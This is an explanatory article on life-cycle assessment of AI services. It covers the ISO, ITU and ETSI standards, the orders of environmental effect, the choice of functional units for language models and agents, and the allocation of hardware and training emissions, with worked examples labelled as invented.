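# Life-cycle assessment of AI services: first-order, second-order and net environmental impacts

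## What a life-cycle assessment measures, and the three orders of effect

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental burdens of a product or service over its whole life, from the mining of raw materials to disposal. Researchers began applying it to artificial intelligence only recently. AI complicates the assessment because, besides running on equipment that has to be built, powered and eventually thrown away, it is used to change other things, such as how a building is heated. Those changes can raise or lower environmental burdens.

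In some smart buildings, sensors record which rooms are occupied, a model on a server predicts when rooms will be empty, and thermostats turn the heating down at those times, which lowers the heating bill. But making the sensors, thermostats and server requires mining metals and manufacturing chips, and the equipment draws electricity all year and eventually becomes electronic waste. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) uses a building of this kind as its running example.

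Which of these burdens an assessment should count depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants the footprint of the AI counts the equipment and leaves out the heating. Someone deciding whether to install the AI also needs to count the heating and estimate what the building would have used without the AI. There may also be less direct effects, since residents who pay less for heating might turn the temperature up or spend the savings on a flight.

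### How an LCA works

The International Organization for Standardization sets the general rules in two standards from 2006, ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. They divide the analyst's work into four phases:

1. Goal and scope definition: the analyst states what the study is for, what function the product provides and which processes count.
2. Inventory: the analyst quantifies the materials and energy that go in and the products, waste and emissions that come out.
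3. Impact assessment: the analyst converts those quantities into environmental effects, such as a contribution to climate change.
4. Interpretation: the analyst draws conclusions and tests how far they depend on uncertain data and on the assumptions.

ETSI's *Methodology for environmental Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) of Information and Communication Technology* (2025), a European standard for digital products, follows the same order.

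The phases are easy to confuse with the life-cycle stages, which are periods in the product's life. ETSI lists four stages, each including transport and energy supply: raw material acquisition, production, use and end-of-life treatment. For a thermostat, these cover mining the copper, making the device, using it, and recycling or dumping it. Ligozat and colleagues list transport separately and then, for simplicity, merge extraction, manufacturing and transport into one "production" phase, so their "production" is broader than ETSI's. Embodied impacts are the impacts of hardware from every stage except use. An analyst must not rule out any stage in advance.

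Compiling the inventory takes most of the work. The analyst breaks the product's life into unit processes, the smallest steps for which there are data on inputs and outputs. Running a server is one, and generating its electricity is another. Economic flows, such as the electricity a power station supplies to a server, link one process to another. Environmental flows, such as ore taken from the ground or carbon dioxide released into the air, pass between a process and nature.

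Ligozat and colleagues take this picture from a 2002 textbook by Heijungs and Suh, who wrote it as linear algebra. Put the economic flows in a matrix $A$, with a column for each process and a row for each product, outputs positive and inputs negative. Put the environmental flows of the same processes in a matrix $B$. If $f$ is the list of products that the user finally needs, then solving $As = f$ gives $s$, the amount by which each process has to run, and the total environmental flows are

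$$g = Bs = BA^{-1}f$$

As an example with invented figures, suppose the building needs 100 hours of server time. The server uses 0.4 kWh an hour, and the power station emits 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. Making the server emitted 1,200 kg, and it will last for 40,000 hours of work. The 100 hours therefore use 40 kWh of electricity, which emits 12 kg, and one four-hundredth of the server's working life, which accounts for 3 kg of the manufacturing emissions. The total is 15 kg, and an analyst who counted only the electricity would miss a fifth of it. A real inventory has far more processes, and some of them depend on each other (power stations need steel, and steelworks need power), which is why the matrix is useful.

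In the impact assessment, the analyst then groups the flows into impact categories, each covering one kind of environmental burden. For climate change, the analyst weights each greenhouse gas by its warming effect relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide, usually over 100 years, and reports the sum as carbon dioxide equivalent. Water use, depletion of metals and toxicity to humans have their own units.

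Most public argument about AI and the environment is about energy and carbon, but a life-cycle assessment counts several categories of impact, mainly because a fix for one problem can make another worse. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) give the example of more efficient computing hardware, which uses less energy but has higher production impacts because its semiconductors take more manufacturing. This moves the burden between life-cycle stages as well as between categories, and measuring electricity alone would show only the improvement.

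The categories should also fit the purpose of the AI. Ligozat and colleagues argue that a study has to cover at least the burden that the AI is supposed to reduce. For a smart building, that is probably carbon. For an application that monitors wildlife, carbon may be irrelevant, and the study should cover effects on animals and plants, including harm from chip factory pollution.

Ligozat and colleagues reject combining the impact categories into a single score. Citing a standard LCA textbook, they argue that deciding how many litres of water are worth a kilogram of carbon dioxide is an ethical judgement, not a scientific one. They make the same objection to an earlier proposal to express every cost and benefit of an AI model in dollars. With separate categories, an AI application can do better in one and worse in another, and the LCA provides no basis for deciding which matters more.

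### Functional unit, system boundary and allocation

Three choices affect the result of an LCA before anyone has measured anything.

The functional unit is the measured amount of service for which the analyst counts impacts. For the heating system, Ligozat and colleagues suggest heating one square metre to 20 °C for one year. The unit matters most in comparisons, because both systems must be assessed for delivering the same service. Using less fuel by leaving a building colder therefore doesn't count as a saving. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) use a checklist from a European handbook, under which a good functional unit specifies what function the system provides, how much of it, for how long and how well.

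The system boundary determines which processes count. A cradle-to-grave study covers every stage, while a cradle-to-gate study stops when the product leaves the factory. The analyst also has to decide whether to include peripheral items, such as the network equipment that carries the thermostat's data or the cooling of the data centre. Small items can be left out, but ETSI's AI guidelines require each omission to be minor in mass, energy and environmental significance, and the analyst must also check that the omissions aren't large in total.

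Allocation is the rule for dividing the environmental impact of shared equipment among its uses. The server in the example probably runs other programs too, so the building should be assigned only part of the impact of manufacturing the server. The analyst divides that impact according to a chosen measure, called a key. Ligozat and colleagues mention execution time as a possible key for servers, the volume of data for networks, and economic value for a data centre that sells both storage and computing. No key is uniquely correct, and a program that moves a lot of data but computes very little will be assigned a larger share under some keys than under others. Two careful analysts can therefore report different footprints for the same AI.

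### First-, second- and higher-order effects

The scheme for sorting the smart building's effects is older than the current interest in AI. It comes from researchers studying the environmental effects of information technology, who had already noticed that computers and networks consume resources and change how much everyone else consumes. For example, a video conference needs servers and screens but may save a plane journey. Ligozat and colleagues take their three orders from a 2010 chapter by Hilty and Hercheui, *ICT and sustainable development*, and a 2016 review by Horner, Shehabi and Azevedo of information technology's indirect energy effects.

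First-order effects are the burdens of the equipment's own life cycle. In the building, these come from mining the materials for the sensors, thermostats, network devices and servers, and from manufacturing, powering and disposing of them. Ligozat and colleagues call this equipment the AI service and the whole smart building the AI solution.

Second-order effects are the changes in environmental burden that come from using the AI in an application, such as the lower demand for heat. They can also be harmful. Ligozat and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a laser sensor on its roof. The sensor adds air resistance, so the car needs more energy to move, which adds to the burden of making and running the electronics.

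Higher-order effects, which some papers call third-order, are later changes in behaviour, markets or society. The best known is the rebound effect, in which people use the money or time they save to consume more. Examples are the resident who turns up the heating and ETSI's case of someone who works from home and uses the spare time for a leisurely drive.

A second-order effect can be far larger or far smaller than the first-order one, since the numbering does not indicate size. Finding out which is larger requires figures for the particular case.

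In 2022 Kaack and co-authors proposed dividing AI's effects on greenhouse gas emissions into computing-related impacts, the immediate impacts of applying AI, and system-level impacts. These categories correspond roughly to the first, second and higher orders. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite Kaack alongside the two older works as if all three used the same division.

People do not use the terms in quite the same way, though, and two of the differences can mislead.

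In the introduction to its standard for digital products, ETSI describes second-order effects as the "environmental load reduction achieved by ICTs" (information and communication technologies), but in the definitions it says they "could be positive or negative". The second version is the usable one, because using the first means assuming that the technology helps, which is what the assessment is supposed to find out.

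The definitions also differ on how large a change must be to count as higher-order. López-Rauhut and colleagues describe third-order effects as large-scale changes in lifestyle and economic structure that follow the widespread use of AI. Ligozat and colleagues include everything from one person's reaction to the transformation of a society. Under the narrower definition, a single household that turns up its heating doesn't clearly belong to any of the three orders. The broader definition therefore seems preferable, and it also fits better with ETSI's example of a leisurely drive.

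The orders also need different methods. An LCA of the equipment is enough for first-order effects. For second-order effects, the analyst has to widen the boundary to the whole application and compare two LCAs, one of the building with the AI and one without it. The difference, including the AI's own burden, is the net effect. Higher-order effects fit this comparison badly. If the functional unit fixes the temperature at 20 °C, the study by definition excludes residents who raise it to 22 °C. Ligozat and colleagues explicitly leave such effects out of their calculation.

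### The framework and the standards

Ligozat and three colleagues at French universities and research institutes first released their article in 2021, and a published version followed in 2022. It covers deep learning, and above all AI promoted as good for the environment. As a research paper it isn't binding, but it contains the clearest statement of the comparison between an application with AI and the same application without it.

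The standards come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a United Nations agency) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The two bodies often issue the same text under different numbers. ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a government or a contract makes them binding.

The oldest of the three that matter here is Recommendation ITU-T L.1410, whose ETSI counterpart is ES 203 199. ITU (2014) announced the joint method in May of that year. ITU's current edition dates from 2024 and ETSI's from January 2025. The method adds requirements for digital goods, networks and services to the ISO rules. One part covers the LCA of a digital product, and another covers comparing that product with whatever it replaces. ETSI concedes that full compliance may not be possible yet, because data and tools are lacking, and asks analysts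 to report and justify any departures. It also puts comparisons between studies by different organisations out of scope, because they would need exactly equivalent assumptions. This limits the method's use for ranking AI models by their published footprints.

Recommendation L.1480, which ITU revised in July 2025, covers how digital products affect greenhouse gas emissions in other sectors. It includes second-order effects and higher-order ones such as rebound, at scales from a single user to the whole world, but excludes environmental impacts other than greenhouse gas emissions.

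The standard specific to AI is Recommendation L.1801, ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which ITU approved on 6 February 2026 and which is in force. It applies L.1410 to the AI system's own footprint and L.1480 to the consequences of using the system, and it does not cover national or worldwide totals. The supporting members listed in ITU's work programme are mostly telecoms operators and equipment makers, including China Telecom, Orange, ZTE and Nokia, along with the Chinese electricity company State Grid, Colombia and the French regulator ARCEP. None of the best-known developers of large AI models is listed, although they hold much of the data an assessment would need.

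ETSI sent a final draft of ES 204 135, its counterpart to L.1801, to its members for a vote in April 2026. The draft's introduction already describes both texts as published, but ETSI does not appear to have released a final version by early December 2026. The two texts are equivalent in technical content, so the draft is a good guide to what L.1801 requires. A separate European standard, prEN 18287, is also in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft, *Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), with an October date.

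Climate change is the only impact category that the AI guidelines make mandatory. ETSI recommends a broad approach and suggests adding water, land, metals and fossil fuels, but leaves the choice to the analyst. This looks weaker than the ISO wording quoted by Ligozat and colleagues, which requires the categories to reflect "a comprehensive set of environmental issues". The gap is wider for second-order effects, because L.1480 has no guidance beyond greenhouse gases, and ETSI leaves any extension to the analyst or to future work. An assessment of the smart building could therefore follow the guidelines and report the water and metals used for the servers, but only greenhouse gases for the change in heating.

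## The AI service, the AI solution and the function they provide

To quantify the environmental impacts of the smart building's AI, an analyst must first decide which devices belong to the AI and what the building is supposed to deliver. Ligozat and colleagues distinguish the AI service, which is all the equipment the AI uses, from the AI solution, which is the complete application. The building's boiler is therefore part of the AI solution but not the AI service.

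This definition of an AI service mentions no software because a program's environmental burden comes from the devices it runs on. Ligozat and colleagues therefore list the tasks that the software performs, from acquiring data to inference (running the trained model on new data), and identify the devices used for each. They aren't strict about the term, and at one point describe an AI service as deep learning code. ETSI and ITU use the term "AI system", which includes the software, but this makes little difference to the count because both terms lead to the same devices.

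The word "use" is ambiguous. In LCA, a server's use phase is all the time it is running, including when it is training a model, but developers who talk about using a model mean inference. Ligozat and colleagues call inference the "application phase" to avoid this confusion.

First- and second-order assessments follow the same method and differ only in scope. A first-order assessment covers the AI service, while a second-order assessment covers the whole AI solution. Since the AI service is part of the AI solution, an LCA of the smart building already includes the impacts of the thermostats and servers, and adding a separately calculated AI footprint would count them twice.

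### The equipment in a smart building

Ligozat and colleagues sort the equipment into three tiers, following a 2021 method from the French environment agency ADEME:

- Terminals: the smart thermostats, the computers on which people develop, train and use the AI, and the computers of IT support staff where the training takes place.
- Network: the network equipment at the training facility and in the buildings that have the thermostats.
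- Data centre: the servers that train the model and the servers that run it, which may be the same machines.

Each tier also has support equipment, such as the data centre's power supplies and cooling. The list leaves out the occupancy sensors, but they are part of the AI service by definition and most obviously belong with the terminals.

The thermostats serve only the smart building, so the analyst counts their production, electricity and disposal in full. The servers also run other programs, so the analyst counts only a share of their production and disposal. For the servers' electricity, Ligozat and colleagues assign the program all of the extra power that a server draws because the program is running, plus a share of the power that the server would draw anyway. If five programs run at once, each is assigned a fifth of that shared power.

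Analysts differ on whether to include data acquisition within the boundary. Plociennik, Watjanatepin and colleagues (2025), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, point out that Ligozat and colleagues include it, while Berthelot and co-authors leave it out of their 2024 assessment of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In the smart building, leaving it out would exclude the occupancy sensors from the assessment. Ligozat and colleagues note that a smart building produces modest amounts of data but needs many devices to collect it.

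### AI on its own and AI inside other products

Recommendation L.1801 and its ETSI counterpart distinguish three situations, according to how far the AI is mixed up with something else.

In the simplest case, the product is wholly AI, such as a large language model that people use directly. The AI service and the AI solution are then almost the same thing. An analyst comparing two such products counts only the AI's own hardware and software.

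AI can also be part of another digital product, which may or may not need it for its main function. ETSI's examples include a geolocation service with AI features and an AI-capable smartphone. A comparison between a video conference with AI and one without has to cover both the AI components and the rest of the digital equipment.

In the remaining situation, AI is part of a product from outside the digital sector, such as a group of lifts that uses AI to plan its journeys, a car with assisted driving, or the smart building. The comparison then also covers parts unrelated to computing. For a smart washing machine, ETSI lists parts such as the water pump, valves and motor. ETSI prefers analysts to follow that sector's LCA rules, but accepts rough estimates based on weight or price where no such rules exist. An analyst who only wants the difference between two washing machines can leave out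 whatever is identical in both.

ETSI adds that the AI components count only if the function in the functional unit needs the AI. This condition affects all comparisons of this kind and means the same physical product can have its AI inside or outside the system boundary, depending on how the analyst words the functional unit.

### The smart fridge

ETSI shows this with a fridge that has two modes. In basic mode it works like any other fridge. In enhanced mode, AI adjusts the cooling to the contents and to the owner's preferences, which keeps food fresh for longer and may save energy. The functional unit is 200 litres of storage space at 5 °C for ten years, and ETSI gives three ways to finish the sentence:

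- If the unit specifies basic mode only, the analyst should leave the AI out.
- If it specifies enhanced mode only, the analyst has to include the AI.
- If it mentions no mode, the analyst should include the AI according to how people typically use the fridge, which may be a mixture of both modes.

For example, suppose making and disposing of the AI's electronics emits 30 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, and running the AI all the time would emit 2 kg a year. Over ten years, the AI's burden is zero under the basic wording and 50 kg under the enhanced wording. If owners typically use enhanced mode 60% of the time, scaling everything by 60% gives 30 kg. But the factory made the electronics whether or not the owner ever switches the AI on, so it seems more accurate to scale only the running emissions, which gives 42 kg. ETSI asks for "relevant allocations" but doesn't specify which of these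 methods to use.

The same objection applies more strongly to the basic wording. A manufacturer could publish a footprint for basic mode that leaves out the chips and sensors, although every fridge sold contains them. The wording is legitimate for someone who wants to know the footprint of cooling alone, but it is misleading as a description of the fridge in the shop.

Another difficulty, which ETSI doesn't discuss, is that none of the three wordings mentions freshness, although enhanced mode keeps food fresh for longer. If less food goes to waste as a result, the environmental burden changes, but a unit defined by litres and degrees counts both modes as the same service.

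### What a functional unit must state

Apart from freshness, the fridge's functional unit fits the handbook's checklist well. It covers what the fridge does (store food in the cold), how much (200 litres), for how long (ten years) and how well (at 5 °C). The functional unit that Ligozat and colleagues suggest for heating also covers all four.

AI systems are harder. ETSI offers example units for five kinds and marks them against the same checklist:

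| AI system and example unit | What | How much | How long | How well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation: prompt tokens and generated tokens | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Image generation: bytes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, within the bytes |
| Speech recognition: bytes of audio | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, within the bytes |
| Video generation: bytes of video | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, within the bytes |
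| Network management: traffic prediction for switching equipment on and off | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

(A token is the unit, often a word or part of a word, in which a language model reads and writes.)

ETSI justifies the missing durations by saying that generating an image takes as long as it takes, though it concedes that a duration would make network management easier to compare. Its marks for quality are generous, because the number of bytes is a poor measure of quality. A larger file can hold a sharper picture, but a picture of the wrong thing can have just as many bytes. In speech recognition, the bytes measure the input recording, so their number is the same however accurate the transcript is.

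For text, ETSI doesn't claim that the unit covers quality. It asks whether quality would mean text that is readable, grammatical, interesting or free of hallucination (made-up content), and leaves the question open. Nothing can establish that 500 tokens are good in the way a thermometer can establish that a room is at 20 °C. Which of ETSI's criteria matters also depends on the reader. A lawyer, for example, can accept dull prose but not an invented court case. ETSI sensibly tells analysts to add quality to the unit, based on the requirements for the particular system, so the number of tokens is only part of a functional unit.

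Tokens are also a weak unit because many models now write out intermediate reasoning, or "thinking tokens", before they answer. ETSI includes these in its example unit for text, but leaves them out when it assesses the unit against the checklist. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model answers a question in 200 tokens and uses 1 Wh, while another gives an equally good 200-token answer after 1,800 thinking tokens and uses 4 Wh. Dividing the energy by all the tokens gives 5 mWh per token for the first model and 2 mWh for the second, so the second looks better despite using four times the energy. Requiring both models to produce the same number of thinking tokens would not help, because those tokens are only a means of producing the answer the user wants.

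### Tokens that are good enough

One response is to keep the token and add the missing conditions. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, count a token only if it belongs to a response that meets a minimum quality score and if it arrives quickly enough. Their example unit is a token from a model that handles five requests a second, with a quality score of 10, a wait of at most one second for the first token and at most 200 milliseconds for each one after it. They then calculate

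$$\text{carbon per functional unit} = \frac{\text{emissions from all tokens}}{\text{number of tokens that meet the conditions}}$$

A bad answer therefore adds to the emissions and contributes nothing to the service.

One study compared the emissions per functional unit of three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). All three summarised news articles on the same type of processor. With a very low quality threshold and one request a second, the smaller models emitted less per unit. Once the threshold passed 5, the smallest model emitted the most, and at 15 it emitted more than 1.8 times as much as the largest. Above four requests a second, the largest model could not keep up and dropped out of the comparison. Which model emits the least therefore depends on the quality threshold in the functional unit, which most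 published figures omit.

The result is only as reliable as the quality score, which came from a reward model, another AI that predicts which answers people will prefer. Wu and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human preferences among the measures they tried, but people can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. They also ran each experiment only once. The reversal of the ranking is believable, but the exact threshold at which it happens may not hold for small models in general.

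### Units for developers, users and agents

In *Position*, a conference paper that argues for life-cycle assessment of machine-learning models, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) base the unit of assessment on who is asking. They suggest a "set of trained foundation models for a language task" for a developer and a "processed batch of queries" for someone who uses a model. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks.

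The two units define the product differently. With the developer's unit, the trained models are the product, and the assessment can end before anyone uses them. With the user's unit, the models are part of the means of production, so the assessment of each batch must include a share of the training as well as the batch's own electricity. A developer deciding whether to train another family of models needs the first figure, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two chatbots.

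Both units lack some detail required by the checklist, since neither includes a number, a duration or a level of quality. Batch size matters a good deal because larger batches keep the hardware busier and lower the burden per query. Fernandez and colleagues probably meant these units as starting points, since they complain that the energy figures from OpenAI and Google are hard to compare without knowing what work the models were doing, and later ask for units based on the performance that the use requires. Their own units would need more detail to meet that standard.

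Berthelot and co-authors used two functional units for Stable Diffusion, a single use of the service and a year of the service. Only the yearly unit accounts for growth in use. If each image takes half the energy but people make three times as many, the burden per image falls while the yearly burden rises.

Plociennik and colleagues prefer to define the unit by the task, such as producing a text on a given subject. People often prompt an AI several times before the result is good enough, and a task-based unit counts all of those attempts towards one text, instead of counting each failed query as another unit of service.

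In its specification for AI, the Green Software Foundation, an industry group that publishes standards for measuring software's emissions, uses tokens as the unit for language models, inferences for classifiers and the number of arithmetic operations for training efficiency. *Beyond Watts*, a personal view by the foundation's executive director, argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need a unit closer to one completed task at an agreed level of quality. It also warns that an organisation can improve its figures by loosening its definition of success, so the unit has to be published with the result.

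Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, work out what difference this makes. Suppose that a task takes $L$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $\rho$, and that each step uses an amount of energy $r$. If one wrong step spoils the attempt, the attempt succeeds with probability $\rho^L$, and the average energy for each success, including the failures before it, is

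$$R = \frac{rL}{\rho^L}$$

In one example, a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one 99%, and the small model uses a tenth of the energy per call. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds in 36% of attempts and the large one in 82%, so the small model's advantage in energy per completed task falls from ten times to about four. According to the formula, the two models use equal energy per completed task at about 56 steps, and on a 60-step task the large model uses less.

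Siraj and Barbati tested the idea on 15 models and two kinds of artificial task, measuring the energy used by the graphics processors (GPUs). In 88 cases, two models swapped places as the task got longer, and the predicted task length for the swap was within the observed range in 72 of them. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per completed task as one with 8 billion. The basic formula relies on strong assumptions, for instance that steps fail independently and that a failed attempt runs to the end before anyone notices. Siraj and Barbati relax both, and stopping failed attempts early moves the crossover to longer tasks. For agents, the case for counting completed tasks seems convincing, but it requires a reliable way to tell that a task is complete, which is easy for a changed flight booking and much harder for a report.

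### A model that serves thousands of applications

Ligozat and colleagues wrote their definition with a smart building in mind. If a building's owner instead rents a general language model to plan the heating, "all the equipment used by the AI" includes the computers that trained the model, and lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren also use that model.

A general-purpose model has no single function, so an analyst can't write a useful functional unit for everything it does. The assessment has to start with one application and include a share of the model, which requires a rule for dividing the training burden. For second-order effects, ETSI asks the analyst to identify a particular user and a particular use, since advising customers and summarising documents have different effects. The net effect of a general-purpose model therefore can't be assessed until its use is specified. For example,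 an analyst can assess the net effect of using it to plan the heating in one building, given a suitable system without AI for comparison.

The model also changes over time. ETSI treats bug fixes, new data and retraining as part of the same AI system as long as the original requirements don't change. If they do, it counts as a new system and may need a new functional unit. This rule works for a heating controller, but it is harder to apply to general models, because developers add abilities with each release and it is hard to say which release changes the requirements. Plociennik and colleagues also ask whether a new version should be assigned some of the burden of earlier versions, but they don't answer the question.

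### A phone that runs AI for a few minutes a day

How much of a phone falls inside the assessment boundary depends first on the product. An assessment of an AI-capable smartphone includes the whole phone, while an assessment of an AI assistant used on the phone includes only a share of it, which Plociennik and colleagues would set by how long the task takes.

But they don't say what to divide that time by. The phone's total time in use is a better choice than the whole day. Suppose that making a phone emits 60 kg, and that its owner uses it for three hours a day, including six minutes with the AI assistant. Dividing by the time in use assigns the assistant 1/30 of the emissions, or 2 kg. Dividing by the whole day assigns it 1/240, or 0.25 kg, but all the apps together would then account for only an eighth of the phone's emissions, leaving the rest unassigned. Ligozat and colleagues reason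 similarly about servers when they divide the power that a machine draws anyway among the programs that are running.

A share based on time can still be too small. Someone who replaces a working phone because it can't run the new assistant causes a whole phone to be manufactured, even if they use the assistant for only six minutes a day. ETSI's worked example on AI for programmers lists changes to users' own hardware among the first-order effects, which suggests that an analyst should check for such purchases before applying any percentage.

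### An agent that calls several models

An agent asked to fix a software fault might use one model to plan, another to write code and a third to check it, and run ordinary programs in between. If several AI systems provide the function together, ETSI requires the analyst to state clearly that the assessment includes more than one. ETSI adds that agents may make this "very complex" but gives no further method.

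*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a simple estimate of energy use that adds the number of model calls to the number of tool calls, weighted for the tools' energy, and multiplies the sum by the energy of a single model call. This rightly includes the tools in the boundary, but it assumes that every model call uses the same energy. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses an estimate of 0.48 mWh per generated token for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and 6.68 mWh for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a fourteenfold difference. An agent that uses both models needs a separate calculation for each. Steps also use more energy as the conversation grows. Siraj and Barbati found that the energy per step rose by up to four times over 150 steps in the smallest models they tested.

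Even "one completed task" is too vague for agents unless the analyst specifies the task. In the tests in *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), some tasks needed no more than 8 model calls and one needed 103. The number of tokens ranged from 52,000 to 8.4 million, a factor of about 160. An average over tasks like these would depend mostly on which ones were sampled.

The coding study also shows how easily an assessment can leave part of an agent outside its boundary. Each agent had to repair a program so that failing tests would pass. The carbon estimate covers only the language models, and excludes the computing used to install the program, the agent's tools and the tests. Yet the tests determine whether the agent has done its job, so they measure the "how well" that token counts omit. ETSI's cut-off rules would allow an analyst to exclude the computing for the tests only after showing that it was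 minor.

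## First-order impacts: the life cycle of the equipment that runs the AI

An AI service has two life cycles. One is a series of software tasks, such as collecting data, training a model and running it on new data. The other covers making, powering and eventually scrapping the devices that carry out those tasks. The environmental burden comes from the devices, so Ligozat and colleagues link each task to the devices it uses. However, developers mostly keep records of the tasks, so they know how long a training run took but seldom know how much copper went into the machine.

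The two don't line up. A server that is training a model is in its use stage, while the model is still in production. Recommendation L.1801 and ETSI's equivalent text resolve this by following the model:

| LCA stage | Hardware | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material acquisition | Obtaining materials for the equipment | None |
| Production | Manufacturing the equipment | Setting requirements, preparing data, design, initial training, testing |
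| Use | Cooling, maintenance and other support | Deployment, inference, monitoring, continual learning |
| End-of-life treatment | Recycling or disposal | Deleting or archiving data |

Continual learning means retraining a model while it is in service. If the smart building's developer trains a heating model on records from other buildings before installing it, that training counts as production, while any monthly updates the model later makes from the building's own occupancy records count as use. Transport, data storage and data transmission each belong to the stage in which they occur. Some publications put deployment under production, so ETSI recommends that analysts state where they put it.

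Analysts must also report training separately, with one figure for initial training and another for continual learning, because, according to ETSI, a developer can measure the first but must make assumptions about the future to estimate the second. Separate figures also help avoid confusion over the word "embodied". ETSI defines embodied emissions as those from every stage except use, which includes the electricity for initial training. López-Rauhut and colleagues call that electricity operational and count only the hardware as embodied. In their assessment of the development of a speech model called Moshi, 105 of the 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent are embodied. Under ETSI's definition, all 319 tonnes would be. Here, "embodied" refers only to the hardware.

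### Dividing the hardware among its users

Once the analyst knows which devices each task uses, the next job is to work out how much of each device to count. The rules of Ligozat and colleagues and of ETSI fit together as follows:

1. Count dedicated equipment, such as the smart thermostats, in full.
2. For a shared server, count a share of its manufacture and disposal, by time or energy.
3. For the server's electricity, count all the extra (dynamic) power that the AI causes, plus $1/n$ of the idle power if $n$ programs are running.
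4. For networks and storage, count a share according to the volume of data.
5. Add a share of the burden of training the model.

Dividing the manufacturing burden by time or by energy can give different results in step 2. If two programs each run on a server for the same number of hours, but one draws three times as much power, each gets half of the burden when it is divided by time. When it is divided by energy, the program that draws more power gets 75%. ETSI doesn't say which method is better.

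An analyst who shares by time should divide by the machine's working hours, for the same reason as with the phone that runs an AI assistant. If a machine has embodied impact $E$ and a lifespan of $L$ hours, works for a fraction $u$ of that lifespan and runs the AI for $t$ hours, the AI's share is

$$E \times \frac{t}{L \times u}$$

For example, suppose making a machine emitted 1,000 kg, and the machine lasts four years (35,040 hours) and works 60% of the time. Each working hour then accounts for about 48 g. Dividing by all 35,040 hours would give 29 g and leave 40% of the emissions unassigned. The two hardware studies discussed below both divide by working hours. Fernandez and colleagues divide by "hardware lifespan", which would also leave emissions unassigned if an analyst reads it as calendar time.

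### Dividing the training among a model's users

For a foundation model, ETSI tells analysts to divide the burden of pre-training and its hardware by the expected number of inferences and the number of models derived from it, where those figures are available. It doesn't explain how to combine the two. Dividing by inferences seems better where the number is known, because equal shares for every derived model, though simple, would assign as much of the training burden to a version with ten users as to one with ten million. The rule also applies to smaller models, so if a developer uses one model to build another, part of the first model's burden counts toward the second.

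Fernandez and colleagues put the whole calculation into one formula. The burden of one inference is

$$C = C_{\text{inference}} + \frac{t \times E}{L} + \frac{C_{\text{experiments}} + C_{\text{training}}}{N}$$

where $C_{\text{inference}}$ is the burden of running the model once, the middle term is the hardware share, and $N$ is the number of inferences over the model's whole lifetime. Nobody knows $N$ until the model has retired, so an analyst has to forecast it.

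Suppose that training and experiments emitted 1,000 tonnes, that the electricity and hardware for each query emit 0.1 g, and that the developer forecasts ten billion queries. The training share is 0.1 g per query, which makes the published figure 0.2 g. The forecast could be wrong in either direction:

| Queries over the model's life | Training share per query | Total per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 g | 1.1 g |
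| 10 billion (the forecast) | 0.1 g | 0.2 g |
| 100 billion | 0.01 g | 0.11 g |

If the model proves popular, the published figure is too high by at most 0.1 g. If a better model replaces it after a billion queries, the published figure is less than a fifth of the true one, and users will have accounted for only 100 of the 1,000 tonnes. The error in this direction has no upper limit. ETSI warns that growing use makes this kind of allocation uncertain, and suggests considering a model's downloads and age. Developers also replace models quickly, so a forecast that assumes a long life understates each query's impact. Publishing the training total alongside the figure per query would at least let readers redo the division.

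### One year of the smart building

The following calculation applies these rules to the smart building's AI for one year. All the figures are invented.

The AI shares a server equally with another program. The server lasts four years, and making and disposing of it emits 1,500 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. It draws 200 W when idle, and the AI adds 100 W. The data centre has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, meaning that it uses 1.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour the server uses, because of cooling and other overheads. The building has 40 thermostats with built-in occupancy sensors. Each thermostat lasts ten years and draws 2 W, and making and disposing of it emits 20 kg. Electricity emits 0.3 kg per kWh everywhere. The developer emitted 9.2 tonnes in designing and training the model, and expects it to serve 20 buildings for five years, or 100 building-years.

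| Item | Calculation | kg CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Server, manufacture and disposal | 1,500 kg ÷ 4 × ½ | 187.5 |
| Server, electricity | (½ × 200 W + 100 W) × 1.2 × 8,760 h × 0.3 kg/kWh | 631 |
| Thermostats, manufacture and disposal | 40 × 20 kg ÷ 10 | 80 |
| Thermostats, electricity | 40 × 2 W × 8,760 h × 0.3 kg/kWh | 210 |
| Share of training | 9,200 kg ÷ 100 | 92 |
| Total | | about 1,200 |

The total leaves out the network equipment and the developers' computers, which a full study would have to include or show to be minor. Whether 1,200 kg is a lot depends on how much heating the AI saves.

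Electricity accounts for 841 kg of the total, or 70%, not counting any electricity in the training share. The thermostats account for nearly a quarter, which an analysis of the server alone would miss. Each thermostat draws only 2 W, but there are 40 of them and they never switch off.

The total depends on how many buildings use the model and on which grid supplies the electricity. If only five buildings ever use the model, the training share rises from 92 kg to 368 kg and the total to about 1,480 kg. If 200 buildings use it, the share falls to 9 kg and the total to about 1,120 kg. On a grid that emits 0.041 kg per kWh, the figure López-Rauhut and colleagues use for France, electricity for the building and the data centre would account for only 115 kg. The total would then be about 470 kg, more than half of it from making and disposing of the server and the thermostats.

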